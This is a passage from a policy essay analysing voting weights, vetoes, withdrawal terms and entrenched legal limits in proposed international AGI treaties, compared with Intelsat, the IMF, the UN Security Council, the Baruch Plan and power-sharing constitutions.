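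Most decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could pass them alone. Its Banzhaf index would be 1 and everyone else's 0, even if other governments held the entire remaining 48%. Some of these decisions may be dangerous. For example, the appended draft treaty lets the project change the 10²⁷ limit but does not list this among the major decisions, so the United States could apparently decide by itself how much training every other member may do.

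Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. These include choosing the AI company, limiting the model specification, deploying models and releasing their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The draft treaty also requires this majority for enforcement, the exclusion of would-be members and amendments to the treaty.

If companies buy the whole 23%, only the other 77% of the equity carries votes, because companies' shares are non-voting. If the two-thirds rule counts only voting equity, the United States then has 52/77 of it, or 67.5%, and can make every major decision alone.

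| Equity counted in the total | US share | Can the US reach two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 points | 52% | No, it needs 14.7 more points |
| 77 points, without company shares | 67.5% | Yes |
| 67 points, also without the shares of countries in good standing | 77.6% | Yes |

MacAskill does not say which total to use. The summary of the plan gives the United States 52% of the votes, which fits the first row. The draft treaty requires two thirds of "vote share", which more naturally excludes nonvoting shares. It is also unclear whether countries in good standing would vote. MacAskill gives voting rights to countries that hold equity, but lists influence over decisions as a benefit only of membership and reserves seats on the board of governors for countries with more than 1% of the investment.

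The result also depends on who buys the 23%. On the 77-point reading, the United States falls below two thirds as soon as other governments buy slightly more than one point, and would then need a partner, though a very small one might be enough. If governments bought all 23 points, it would need partners with 14.7 points. The project would sell the shares in stages, so if unsold shares don't count, the United States would start with at least 67.5% while the project was choosing its AI company and agreeing its first limits on the model specification.

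The plan's main text has a second safeguard that would prevent this. A major decision also needs the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States would need five partners, and any four founders, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, could block a decision. But the appended draft treaty omits this condition and requires only two thirds of the vote share. On the 77-point reading, the United States could amend the treaty without anyone else's consent. The omission is probably an oversight, since MacAskill's stated reason for the rule is to constrain US power over the most important decisions. He would also give founders technical means of resistance, such as kill switches in data centres. But if states signed the draft treaty as written, the founders would have no such legal right.

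Restoring the condition would protect only founders. Even if all 100 points count, the nine founders hold 67, just over two thirds, so together they could pass any major decision against every other country, including members that had paid for the remaining 23%.

### Rules in existing organisations

Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill modelled the plan, began in 1964 with a similar imbalance. According to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), the United States had 61 of 100 votes, the European members had 30.5 (including Britain's 8.4), and Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5.

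The United States had enough votes to win ordinary decisions alone, but a quorum also required members with at least 8.5 other votes. On 14 important matters, a decision needed 12.5 votes beyond those of the largest member, so the United States needed at least one European partner. After 60 days without agreement, the requirement fell to 8.5 for decisions on the type of satellite system and on particular budgets, contracts and launches in the project's early phases. Canada, Australia and Japan could then supply exactly 8.5 votes, so a united Europe could delay these decisions but not stop them. Britain's 8.4 votes fell just short, so the United States always needed at least two partners at the start.

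On the ten other matters, including charges and new members' quotas, a united Europe could at first block decisions indefinitely. This protection was temporary because new members could receive up to 17 votes in total, which would reduce everyone else's share. At that limit, the new members, Canada, Australia and Japan would together have about 24 votes, so the United States could get the 12.5 additional votes it needed without Europe. The United States would still hold about 50.6% of the votes, so the other members could never outvote it.

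A permanent agreement replaced this arrangement in 1973. It capped each governor at 40% of the votes and divided any excess equally among the others (United Nations, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, 1981). A substantive decision needed the approval of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes or all but three governors, however many votes they held. A governor with 40% could block the first kind of majority alone but needed three allies to block the second. The cap and the second kind of majority denied the United States a veto but left it hard to outvote. Small members had less protection, because a few large ones could reach two thirds without them.

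The IMF's 85% rule lets any group with more than 15% of the votes block a decision. The United States can do this alone. Germany, France, Britain and Italy can do it if they vote together, since they hold 16.4% between them. African states can't, because the African Union's members together hold 5.2% of the quotas, according to T20 Brasil's *Reimagining the IMF*.

Amendments to the IMF's founding treaty need separate majorities of members and of votes. A reform agreed in 2010 needed acceptance by 113 of 189 members holding 85% of the votes, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017). Any 77 members, however poor, could have blocked it. Petróczy cites some scholars who want IMF decisions in general to need a majority of members as well as a majority of weighted votes.

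The 85% rule can also obstruct measures that nearly everyone supports. The 2023 quota increase takes effect only after members with 85% of the quotas consent in writing, so it needs US support a second time (IMF, 2025). In April 2026 the IMF's head still hoped that the US Congress would approve it (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop climate plans*). The IMF later moved the deadline for consent to 15 November (Yaregal, 2026, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota Increase*). If a treaty gives one state a blocking share, that state's legislature may in practice be able to block measures.

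**The Council of the European Union.** Most laws need the support of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population, according to Forethought's informal overview of voting structures. With 27 members, 15 must agree, so any 13 can block a law, even the 13 smallest, which have only about a tenth of the EU's people. States with more than 35% of the population can also block a law, but only if at least four states vote against it. Germany, France and Italy have almost half the population, yet they still need a fourth state of any size. The rule protects many small states, or a few large ones, acting together, but it doesn't protect a single state of any size or a region of a few small states with an unusual interest. The Council requires unanimity on tax and security, which suggests that members did not trust the double majority for those subjects.

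The International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, divides its 36-member council by economic interest. Forethought lists three chambers of four states each, for the largest consumers of the relevant minerals, the largest investors in seabed mining, and exporters of the same minerals from land. A fourth chamber has 24 developing states. Substantive decisions need two thirds of the whole council and at least a tie in each chamber, so three of the four investor states can block a measure that the other 33 members support. One or two dissenting states in a chamber of four cannot block it in this way, and a state mainly concerned with the marine environment has no chamber for that interest.

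| Rule | Who can block | Who can lose despite objecting |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964, important matters | The United States; at first, a united Europe, in some cases for only 60 days | Any other single member |
| IMF, 85% of votes | The United States; other groups with more than 15% | All African members together |
| EU Council, ordinary laws | 13 states; four or more states with over 35% of the population | Any single state; the three largest together |
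| Seabed council, substantive matters | 13 members; three states in a small chamber | One or two states in a small chamber; interests with no chamber |

An AI agency could copy the International Seabed Authority's chambers, with one each for states that have leading AI companies, states that make chips and states that depend on both. The third chamber could then block decisions by the first two that would put its members at risk. But if every decision needed the consent of all three, a few AI powers could also block any new limit on training. Drafters could avoid this by requiring the dependent states' consent to loosen a limit but not the AI powers' consent to tighten one. The AI powers would probably resist such a rule, and they could make it useless by refusing to join.

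### The objection that weights protect the strong

Weighted voting usually gives more votes to members with money or technology, who are also best able to protect themselves. Under MacAskill's plan, a country with about 4% of the world's people would have a majority of the votes. A single government could then outvote all the others and harm them, because a majority of votes need not include a majority of states or people.

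Weights can also stay in place after the facts that justified them change. China's share of the World Bank is around 6%, less than half of what the bank's economic formula suggests, according to The Standard's *China's funding of development institutions is up sharply, but its power still lags*. US and other Western officials have resisted changes that would give China more votes, arguing that there is no consensus and that China lacks transparency. In an AI project, members that were ahead at the founding could likewise use their votes to keep their shares after others caught up.

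MacAskill grants that his choice of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but replies that a fairer plan might not be feasible. He argues that the United States leads in AI and, without a joint project that it dominates, would most likely dominate AI anyway, with no partners able to restrain it. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that other countries could get most of the benefits of a joint project through real influence over a few decisions, while the United States handled the rest.

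There is some historical support for this. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States could have built a satellite system alone but accepted limits on its control, partly to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. By contrast, according to Forethought's overview, the United States wanted weighted votes in the Seabed Authority, did not get them and never joined.

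The same history suggests that allies could ask for more than MacAskill gives them. The United States depends on them more for AI than it did for satellites. For example, it needs Dutch lithography machines. Intelsat's members accepted the 1964 terms partly because they expected the US lead to shrink before the permanent agreement, and in 1973 they did get the 40% cap. MacAskill's draft treaty promises a similar renegotiation within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. By then AGI may have greatly increased the US lead, leaving Washington little reason to give up votes.

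Feasibility is therefore a reasonable argument for a large US share, but a weak one for leaving out the founders' condition. Without it, allies could pay for the project and still have no say over when it deployed AGI, much as if the United States had built AGI alone.

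## Vetoes and the right to leave

A veto lets a single member stop a decision, so it protects its holder against any harmful vote, regardless of the size of the majority or how the treaty weights votes. It does not protect members who lack one and, like a unanimity rule, offers no protection when the body fails to stop someone else from causing harm.

The more veto holders there are, the more useful measures get blocked. Suppose each holder independently objects to one in ten useful measures. Then 81% of useful measures pass with two holders, 59% with five, and 21% with 15. Negotiators therefore have good reason to grant few vetoes, which leaves most of the states that might need protection without one. These states usually have the right to leave instead.

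### A council of two

In November 2025, two months after Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty, a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both men work, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations but replaces the 15-member council with one that starts with only the United States and China. The council appoints the director-general, sets policy and the budget, and approves challenge inspections, all by consensus. Each member can also veto any decision by the agreement's technical body, including changes to the training limits. The council may invite other parties to its debates and show them sensitive information, but they have no vote.

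The commentary on the council's article argues that no agreement can work without both countries, and that their lead in AI will give them an outsized say whatever its terms. Other powerful states, such as the remaining permanent members of the UN Security Council, will join only if the agreement serves their interests. The drafters leave it to negotiation which of these states should get seats. Elsewhere, they add that a small council would let the agreement adapt faster, because fewer parties would have to consent to a change. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the two countries may end up being the council's only members.

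| | September 2025 treaty | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 members with one vote each | The United States and China at first, each with a veto |
| Can the United States or China lose a vote? | Yes | No |
| Amending the treaty | Any party can block | Council consensus is enough |
| Runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Go ahead if the agency does not respond in 30 days | Need written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
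| Who funds the regular budget | All parties | Council members |

The last row comes from *Article III* of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty and its counterpart in the later agreement. Other parties to the November agreement pay nothing towards the regular budget, which partly compensates them for having no vote.

They give up a lot in return. A training run of 10²² operations takes about a week on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, equipment that cost around $500,000 in 2025. If a Brazilian hospital network wanted to train a diagnostic model using more computation than that, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve it in writing, and either could refuse. The technical body may grant easier terms for medical technology, but either council member could veto those too. The veto protects the two powers, but each can also use it to hold back anyone else's AI industry.

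Washington and Beijing could also do harm by agreeing. The technical body may allow runs above the 10²⁴ limit for activities that its director-general considers safe. If both countries wanted such exceptions for their own projects, no other party could object, even if the projects endangered everyone. Under the September treaty, they would have needed the support of other council members. The two could also amend the November agreement, binding every other party to a text it had never accepted.

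The two powers are much better protected from each other. Neither can use the council against the other, and because large runs are banned by default, a deadlock leaves the ban in place. However, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run at the limit five years from now would produce as capable a model as a run about 240 times larger would today. The agreement restricts AI research to slow this trend, but if that fails, the limit has to be lowered. As in the September treaty, the director-general can lower it for 30 days, but either power can then end the reduction by refusing to approve it.

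The article on the council also makes no exception for a member whose own conduct is in question. As written, the United States could block a challenge inspection of an American data centre, and China could block one of a Chinese data centre. The draft partly makes up for this by having each country use its own intelligence services to check on the other, without needing the council's permission. That might reveal a violation, but the accused country could still block the council from acting on it.

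### The Baruch Plan

Diplomats argued over the same problem in 1946, when the new technology was the atomic bomb. On 14 June, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a US plan to the 12-nation UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, and license and inspect the rest.

Baruch wanted certain and immediate punishment for five violations, according to his speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). These were possessing or using a bomb illegally, possessing or separating bomb material illegally, seizing the authority's plants, interfering with its work, and running dangerous projects without its licence. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if all five permanent members agreed. Baruch said that for these offences "there must be no veto to protect those who violate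 their solemn agreements". He proposed no change to the veto on other subjects. He argued mainly that punishment had to be fast, because once the authority had built plants around the world, a state that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

The Soviet Union objected to the plan's sequence as well as its voting rule. Under the plan, the United States would have stopped making bombs and disposed of its stockpile only after the control system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, as a US diplomatic telegram (Smith, 1946) reported that June.

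He explained his objection to losing the veto at the meeting of 5 March 1947, recorded in the UN Security Council's *Security Council official records, 2nd year* (1947). He argued that the majority in the control agency might take one-sided decisions and that the Soviet people could not count on its goodwill, so they could not let it decide the fate of their economy. Another Soviet delegate, Andrei Vyshinsky, later called the proposed agency a trust that the United States would dominate through votes it could always rely on.

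The Soviet Union was in the minority in the commission, as it had calculated. On 20 December 1946, the commission approved the plan in principle by 10 votes to none, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved* (1946). Poland abstained, and Gromyko had withdrawn from the discussion. Ten days later, the commission adopted its report, including the ban on vetoes over punishment, by the same vote, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so it was never put into effect, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The U.S. Department of Energy's *International Control* describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947.

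The Soviet Union was rushing to build its own bomb, so it was not a disinterested critic, but its fear of a permanent hostile majority was reasonable. Removing the veto would probably not have achieved much either, because punishing a great power against its will means fighting it, whatever the voting rule. Dean Acheson, who had led the US committee behind an earlier version of the plan, wrote in his memoirs that Moscow could only have read the punishment clause as an attempt to turn the UN into an alliance behind an American threat of war.

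Rufo Guerreschi leads a coalition that still wants a US–China AI treaty inspired by the Baruch Plan. The agreement proposed in November 2025, however, keeps the veto, as Gromyko wanted. China can never be outvoted in the agreement's council, which makes it easier for China to join, but a council member that violates the agreement can veto action against itself.

### The Security Council's record

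The five permanent members have kept the veto that Baruch wanted to limit. By the end of 2025 they had used it more than 300 times. The Soviet Union and Russia together cast about half of these vetoes and the United States about 90, while Britain and France had cast none since 1989. Counts differ slightly depending on whether they include votes on amendments, and all of them omit the threatened vetoes that persuade sponsors to weaken or drop a text.

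Countries with a veto have mostly used it to protect themselves and their allies. In February 2022, 11 of the Security Council's 15 members voted for a resolution deploring Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Russia vetoed it. From 2011, Russia vetoed more than 15 texts on the war in Syria, often together with China. The United States vetoed six drafts on the war in Gaza between October 2023 and September 2025, three of which all 14 other members supported. The same has happened with dangerous technology. In April 2024, Russia vetoed a draft that reaffirmed the ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit.

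The veto's defenders reply that it exists to keep the great powers in the organisation and to prevent a majority from ordering a war against one of them, not to protect civilians. The Council did recommend force against North Korea, a Soviet ally, in June 1950, but only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. There is a strong case for a rule that normally blocks such resolutions when there are nuclear-armed states on both sides.

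Attempts to restrain the Security Council veto in cases of mass atrocity have relied on promises. In 2015, France and Mexico asked the permanent members to suspend it voluntarily in such cases. A code of conduct from the same year commits its signatories not to vote against credible drafts meant to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. More than 100 states support each initiative. France and Britain back the code, but both had stopped using their vetoes long before it was written. The United States, Russia and China do not back it.

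In April 2022, the General Assembly decided to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto and to invite the state that cast it to explain why. The Assembly cannot overturn the veto. Permanent members blocked more than a dozen further draft resolutions over the next three and a half years, so the debates have evidently not deterred them much.

The Charter does set one binding limit, which requires a state that is party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully. The rule does not cover sanctions or force, and in recent decades members have mostly ignored it. An AI treaty could adopt a stronger version that barred members from voting on inspections of their own sites or on findings against them. Drafters would have to include it from the start. Any of the five permanent members can block reform of the UN veto, because all five must ratify amendments to the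 Charter. The two council members in the November agreement would have the same power to block reform.

In a council of two, however, this rule would make things worse. If the United States had to abstain in a case about its own conduct, China would decide alone. A fair hearing would need more council members or an outside judge.

### Vetoes for groups

Some countries give vetoes to vulnerable groups. Bosnia and Herzegovina's constitution, part of the 1995 peace agreement that ended its war, divides the 15 seats in the upper house of parliament equally among Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. Three of a group's five delegates can declare a proposal destructive of the group's "vital interest". The proposal then needs a majority within each of the three groups. If most delegates of another group dispute the claim, a commission with one delegate from each group tries to settle it. If it fails within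 five days, the case goes to the Constitutional Court. The court upheld the Croat delegates' objection to a higher education law in 2004 but rejected their objection to a broadcasting law in 2005.

The constitution does not define a vital interest, so a group can claim that almost anything threatens one. It also gives no delegates to citizens outside the three peoples, such as Roma and Jews. These citizens have no veto and could not stand for the upper house, an exclusion the European Court of Human Rights found discriminatory in 2009.

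The political scientist Arend Lijphart gave the best-known defence of such vetoes in *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977). A minority can sit in a governing coalition and still lose every vote there, and Lijphart argued that only a veto fully guarantees its protection. He accepted that this could lead to tyranny by the minority, but gave three reasons to expect groups to use their vetoes sparingly. Every group has a veto, so a group that overuses its own invites the others to retaliate. Having a veto also makes a group feel secure, which makes it less likely to need it. Finally, leaders can see that permanent deadlock would hurt their own people.

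Donald Horowitz, an American scholar of ethnic conflict, disagreed. In *Ethnic Power Sharing* (2014), he argued that guarantees of this kind tend to cause deadlock, and that a group which has won a veto will not give it up once the danger has passed. He also doubted that majorities would willingly grant one. Horowitz preferred electoral rules that make politicians seek votes outside their own group, so that leaders have a reason to compromise before any vote.

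Experience in different places supports each of them. In Belgium, three quarters of the members of a language group in parliament can suspend a bill that threatens relations between the communities, and the government must then propose a solution. Language groups have used this procedure only twice, in 1985 and 2010, which fits Lijphart's prediction. But the procedure only delays a bill, so it is weaker than a veto.

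Cyprus fits Horowitz's argument. Its 1960 constitution required separate majorities of Greek and Turkish Cypriot legislators to pass tax laws, and the Turkish Cypriots blocked taxes in a dispute over other parts of the settlement. In November 1963, the Greek Cypriot president proposed abolishing several of the minority's safeguards, including vetoes, and fighting broke out the next month.

In Northern Ireland, any 30 of the assembly's 108 members could demand that a measure win support from both unionists and nationalists. In November 2015, the assembly voted 53 to 52 for same-sex marriage, but the Democratic Unionist Party used this power to block it. The party had used a safeguard for two communities to deny a right to a third group, which had no veto. Parties agreed in 2020 that members of at least two parties would have to sign such a demand.

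Bosnia is widely cited as a case of gridlock. *Of Veto Players and Entity-Voting* (Birgit Bahtić-Kunrath, 2011) found that entity voting obstructed reform far more than the vital interest veto did. Entity voting lets two thirds of the members from either of the country's two territorial units stop a law without claiming a vital interest and without court review. The comparison suggests that it matters how easily a group can trigger its veto and whether anyone checks the reason.

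In *Powersharing, Protection, and Peace* (2016), Scott Gates and colleagues compared countries from 1975 to 2010. They found less civil conflict where institutions limited what any government could do, for example through independent courts and protection of religious practice. They found no equally consistent benefit from arrangements that bring groups into joint decisions, a category that includes mutual vetoes. This is weak evidence against vetoes, because countries usually adopt them when they are already close to war.

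In an AI agency, states without leading AI companies might hold a group veto over decisions that would raise the risk to everyone. The evidence favours limiting the veto to a short list of subjects, requiring several states to trigger it, and having someone other than those states review their claim. Horowitz's alternative is hard to copy because governments do not need the votes of other countries' citizens.

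*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving researchers and affected communities, such as groups under surveillance, a veto over military uses of AI research. Predefined conditions would trigger the veto, and it could be appealed. Universities and funders could adopt it without a treaty. The paper's mathematical model gives little reason to expect the veto to work, because it assumes that a veto makes responsibility fully enforceable. The paper also concedes that hostile actors might capture the vetoes, and that deeper inequalities of power would remain.

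### Opt-outs and withdrawal

An opt-out exempts a member from a decision while it stays in the organisation. It works well when any harm from the decision stays within the borders of the states that accept the decision. Since 2015, for example, EU members have been able to ban the growing of genetically modified crops that the EU has authorised, and 19 of the 28 members soon did so for all or part of their territory. A joint AI project could likewise let each state refuse to use a shared model in its own courts or police. This would not help a persecuted minority whose government chose to use the model.

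Opt-outs fail when the dangerous activity affects everyone. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling by the required three-quarters majority. Its rules exempt any member that objects in time. Norway objected and still hunts whales commercially. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Both moves defeated the purpose of the vote for the states that wanted to protect whales. An opt-out from a limit on AI training would likewise defeat the limit's purpose, and the danger to other states could be far greater. If the majority instead raised the limit, a cautious state could opt out and ban large training runs at home, but a catastrophe that began elsewhere would still reach it.

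Leaving has the same weakness and usually greater drawbacks. Most treaties contain an exit clause (Helfer 2012, *Terminating Treaties*). If a treaty has none, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally bars a state from leaving unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Members of an AI treaty without an exit clause might therefore never be able to leave.

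The November 2025 agreement lets a party withdraw on 12 months' notice if the party itself decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Article XV of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty requires the same notice, while the Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days.

During that year, the departing state must hand over every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s, along with its advanced chipmaking equipment, or permanently disable them. It cannot buy replacements afterwards, because the agreement denies AI chips to non-parties. It can also still face sanctions and, as a last resort, force if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

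These terms are meant to stop a state from joining, waiting for its rivals to slow down, and then leaving with its data centres intact to race ahead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so a year's warning would give the other side time to respond.

But the terms also remove the protection that a right to leave is supposed to give. Suppose the United States and China amend the agreement in a way that seriously harms Kenya. Kenya can attend the review conference held every three years or send the council a recommendation, which the council may ignore. If Kenya leaves instead, it loses the computers that its banks and hospitals may by then depend on, and it is still exposed to any risk the two powers have accepted on the world's behalf.

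The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the possibility of leaving can make an organisation listen to its members. That works only if the other members need the one that might leave. Withdrawal by the United States or China could end the agreement, so the threat of it gives each of them a second veto in practice. The Netherlands would also have some leverage because of its lithography machines, while Kenya would have almost none.

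The United States and China would also find it easiest to leave on their own terms. Neither the article on the council nor the one on withdrawal suspends a departing member's vote, so the United States could apparently vote on which arrangements for taking over its own chips were acceptable. If it kept the chips, the other parties would have to confront a nuclear-armed state to take them. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to exit are hard to enforce, and note that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest that worried parties could add shutdown switches controlled by a rival, or keep important data centres in third countries that could seize them. Their draft includes neither measure, so its exit terms would constrain Kenya much more than the United States or China.

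## Rights and powers that no vote can override

A state with no veto and no safe way to leave, like Kenya under the November agreement, needs protection that does not depend on winning votes. A founding treaty can provide some of this protection through entrenched limits, which are restrictions on a body's powers that its ordinary votes cannot override. These limits can also protect people from their own governments.

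### How a treaty can limit a body

One option is a closed list of powers, in which the treaty names everything the body may do and gives it no other authority. In 1993, the World Health Organization's assembly voted 73 to 40 to ask the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether using nuclear weapons would be legal. The court refused in 1996 because the question fell outside the organisation's functions. It did answer a similar question from the UN General Assembly, which has broader powers.

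A closed list binds only the body, so its members can still act together outside it, as the members of Trager's agency would when they stopped trading with listed states. A list can also depend on definitions that are easy to change. The agreement Scher and colleagues proposed in November 2025 would restrict "only research that would materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine verification, but its technical body could change which research this covers unless the United States or China objected.

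A treaty can also prohibit particular acts. The IAEA's statute forbids the agency from attaching to its assistance any political, economic or military conditions that conflict with the statute, and an AI agency that shared models could adopt the same rule. Drafters need to specify whether a prohibition binds the body, its members or both. If a treaty only forbids the council from ordering an attack, a group of members can still attack without its order. A decision that breaches a prohibition is legally invalid, but members may keep obeying it until a court or other reviewer rejects it. A member that breaches a prohibition must stop and repair the harm, and the states it injured may suspend some of their own obligations towards it.

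Individual rights protect people directly, so they apply even when no state has lost a vote. They mostly bind states, because states are the parties to human rights treaties. A victim can seek a remedy against a state in national courts and sometimes from an international body. Suing an international organisation is much harder, since most have immunity in national courts.

These limits offer little protection if a majority can delete them, so a treaty also needs a stricter rule for amendments. Changing the UN Charter requires approval from two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Bosnia's constitution goes further and forbids any amendment that reduces the rights it guarantees. The stricter rule must also cover changes to the amendment rule itself, or a majority could first lower the requirement and then delete the right.

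All the parties to a treaty can agree to end or replace it, whatever its amendment clause requires. Entrenching a right or power in the treaty therefore protects it from a majority of governments, but not from all of them acting together. Governments might well all agree to avoid limits on what they do within their own countries, and in that case only law from outside the treaty can limit them.

### Law that already applies

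Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when the parties conclude it. A peremptory norm is a rule that the international community of states as a whole accepts as allowing no exceptions. Under Article 64, an existing treaty also becomes void if it conflicts with a new peremptory norm.

The convention doesn't list the peremptory norms. In 2022 the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, gave eight examples. Six are the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, racial discrimination and apartheid, slavery, and torture. The other two are the basic rules of humanitarian law and the right of self-determination. The eight norms cover some attacks on non-parties and the worst forms of persecution, but none forbids exposing humanity to a risk or cutting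 off a bloc's supply of chips. The text of a harmful decision may also look harmless. For example, a vote to let governments use a shared model for police work wouldn't conflict with any peremptory norm, even if one of them then used the model for persecution.

If a treaty conflicts with an existing peremptory norm, Article 53 also voids the whole treaty, because Article 44 of the same convention does not allow the offending clause to be struck out alone. This could matter for both the September 2025 treaty and the November agreement, which let a party bomb a data centre in a state that has attacked nobody. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and argue that the speed of the threat may require acting first. But Article 51 refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many states reject the use of force against a threat that is not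 yet imminent. If the clause did authorise aggression, a state that wanted to train a forbidden model could argue that the training ban was void too. A court would more likely read the clause narrowly, since it allows only necessary and proportionate action.

Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty with more than 170 parties, lets states suspend many of the treaty's rights in an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation. They may never suspend the right to life, the right to recognition as a person before the law, freedom of thought, conscience and religion, or the bans on torture, slavery, imprisonment for debt and retroactive criminal punishment. They may suspend the rights to privacy and free expression. In an emergency over a dangerous AI system, a government might therefore lawfully track researchers or stop them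 from publishing, but it could not punish them for research that was legal when they did it. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it, so it is not bound by the treaty.

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state that has not consented to it, so a non-party need not obey a training limit or admit inspectors. The parties to the September and November drafts would agree not to treat a justified attack on a data centre as aggression, but that agreement would not bind a non-party that was attacked. Article 34 does not protect non-parties from economic pressure, because the parties can still refuse to sell them chips unless a trade agreement forbids it.

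### Do these limits bind organisations?

Human rights treaties were written for states, and an international AI agency could not join the Covenant. However, the ICJ said in 1980 that international organisations must obey the general rules of international law, their own constitutions and the treaties they have joined. Most lawyers accept that the general rules include peremptory norms. The International Law Commission concluded that an organisation's decision creates no obligation to the extent that it conflicts with a peremptory norm.

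Lawyers disagree more about other human rights. Some argue that an organisation has only the powers its member states gave it, and that states cannot give it a freedom to violate rights when they never had that freedom. Others reply that an organisation is a separate legal person which never accepted human rights duties, and that many of these duties make sense only for a government with territory and police. Member states keep their own human rights obligations when they vote and when they carry out a decision, but in practice a government and an organisation can each blame the other for a violation.

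The dispute is sharpest over the UN Security Council. UN members must carry out its binding decisions, and Article 103 of the UN Charter gives Charter obligations priority over other treaties. The jurist Hans Kelsen argued in *The Law of the United Nations* (1950) that the Council's task is to maintain peace, which does not always mean enforcing the law. In a 1993 case about Bosnia, the ICJ judge Elihu Lauterpacht wrote that Article 103 cannot override a peremptory norm. He worried that the Council's arms embargo might have made UN members unwitting supporters of genocide. The Commission's 2022 commentary supports Lauterpacht's view, although some governments feared that states would use the rule to excuse disobeying the Council.

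Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a member's Charter obligations would prevail over a conflicting decision by a new AI agency. But if the Security Council adopted the agency's decision as its own, for example by ordering sanctions on a state that had broken a training limit, Article 103 would favor the decision. The targeted state could then rely on little except peremptory norms and the Charter's own principles.

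### The Council of Europe's convention

One treaty on AI and human rights already exists, though it is not yet in force. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. Parties must keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must protect privacy and equality, assess risks, provide remedies for violations, and consider banning uses that are incompatible with human rights. The convention mostly applies existing rights to AI and does not create new ones.

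The convention has wide exemptions. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, provided the activities respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development before a system is in use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so it might not cover a dangerous training run. If a government used AI to find followers of a banned religion and called this national security, the victims would have to rely on other human rights law.

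The convention's duties apply fully to public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each party chooses whether to apply the same duties or take other suitable measures. Norway chose to apply the duties, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, had not declared a choice by late October 2026.

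By then the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and enters into force at least three months after that requirement is met. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states.

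Until then, signatories must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains. The article cites the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it is binding in form but so far mainly signals support. Signing gives governments some reputational benefit, while ratification may require a parliamentary vote or new domestic laws.

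Even if it were in force, the convention would do little to restrain an international AI body. Only states and the EU can join it. A conference of the parties would monitor how they applied it, but Portfolio notes that the conference would be neither a court nor an authority that could impose sanctions. The text is hard to change because every party must accept an amendment, but a party can leave on about three months' notice.

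### Promises in the AI drafts

The Stubb–Støre call, published by the President of Finland, says AI should comply with international law but sets no limits on the institution it proposes. MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI plan contains more specific promises. The draft treaty that Forethought published with it would give countries in good standing commitments that nobody would use AI to violate any country's sovereignty "or to persecute people on its own soil". It is unclear whether members would be promising not to persecute their own people or only those of other countries. The plan's main text mentions sovereignty but not persecution.

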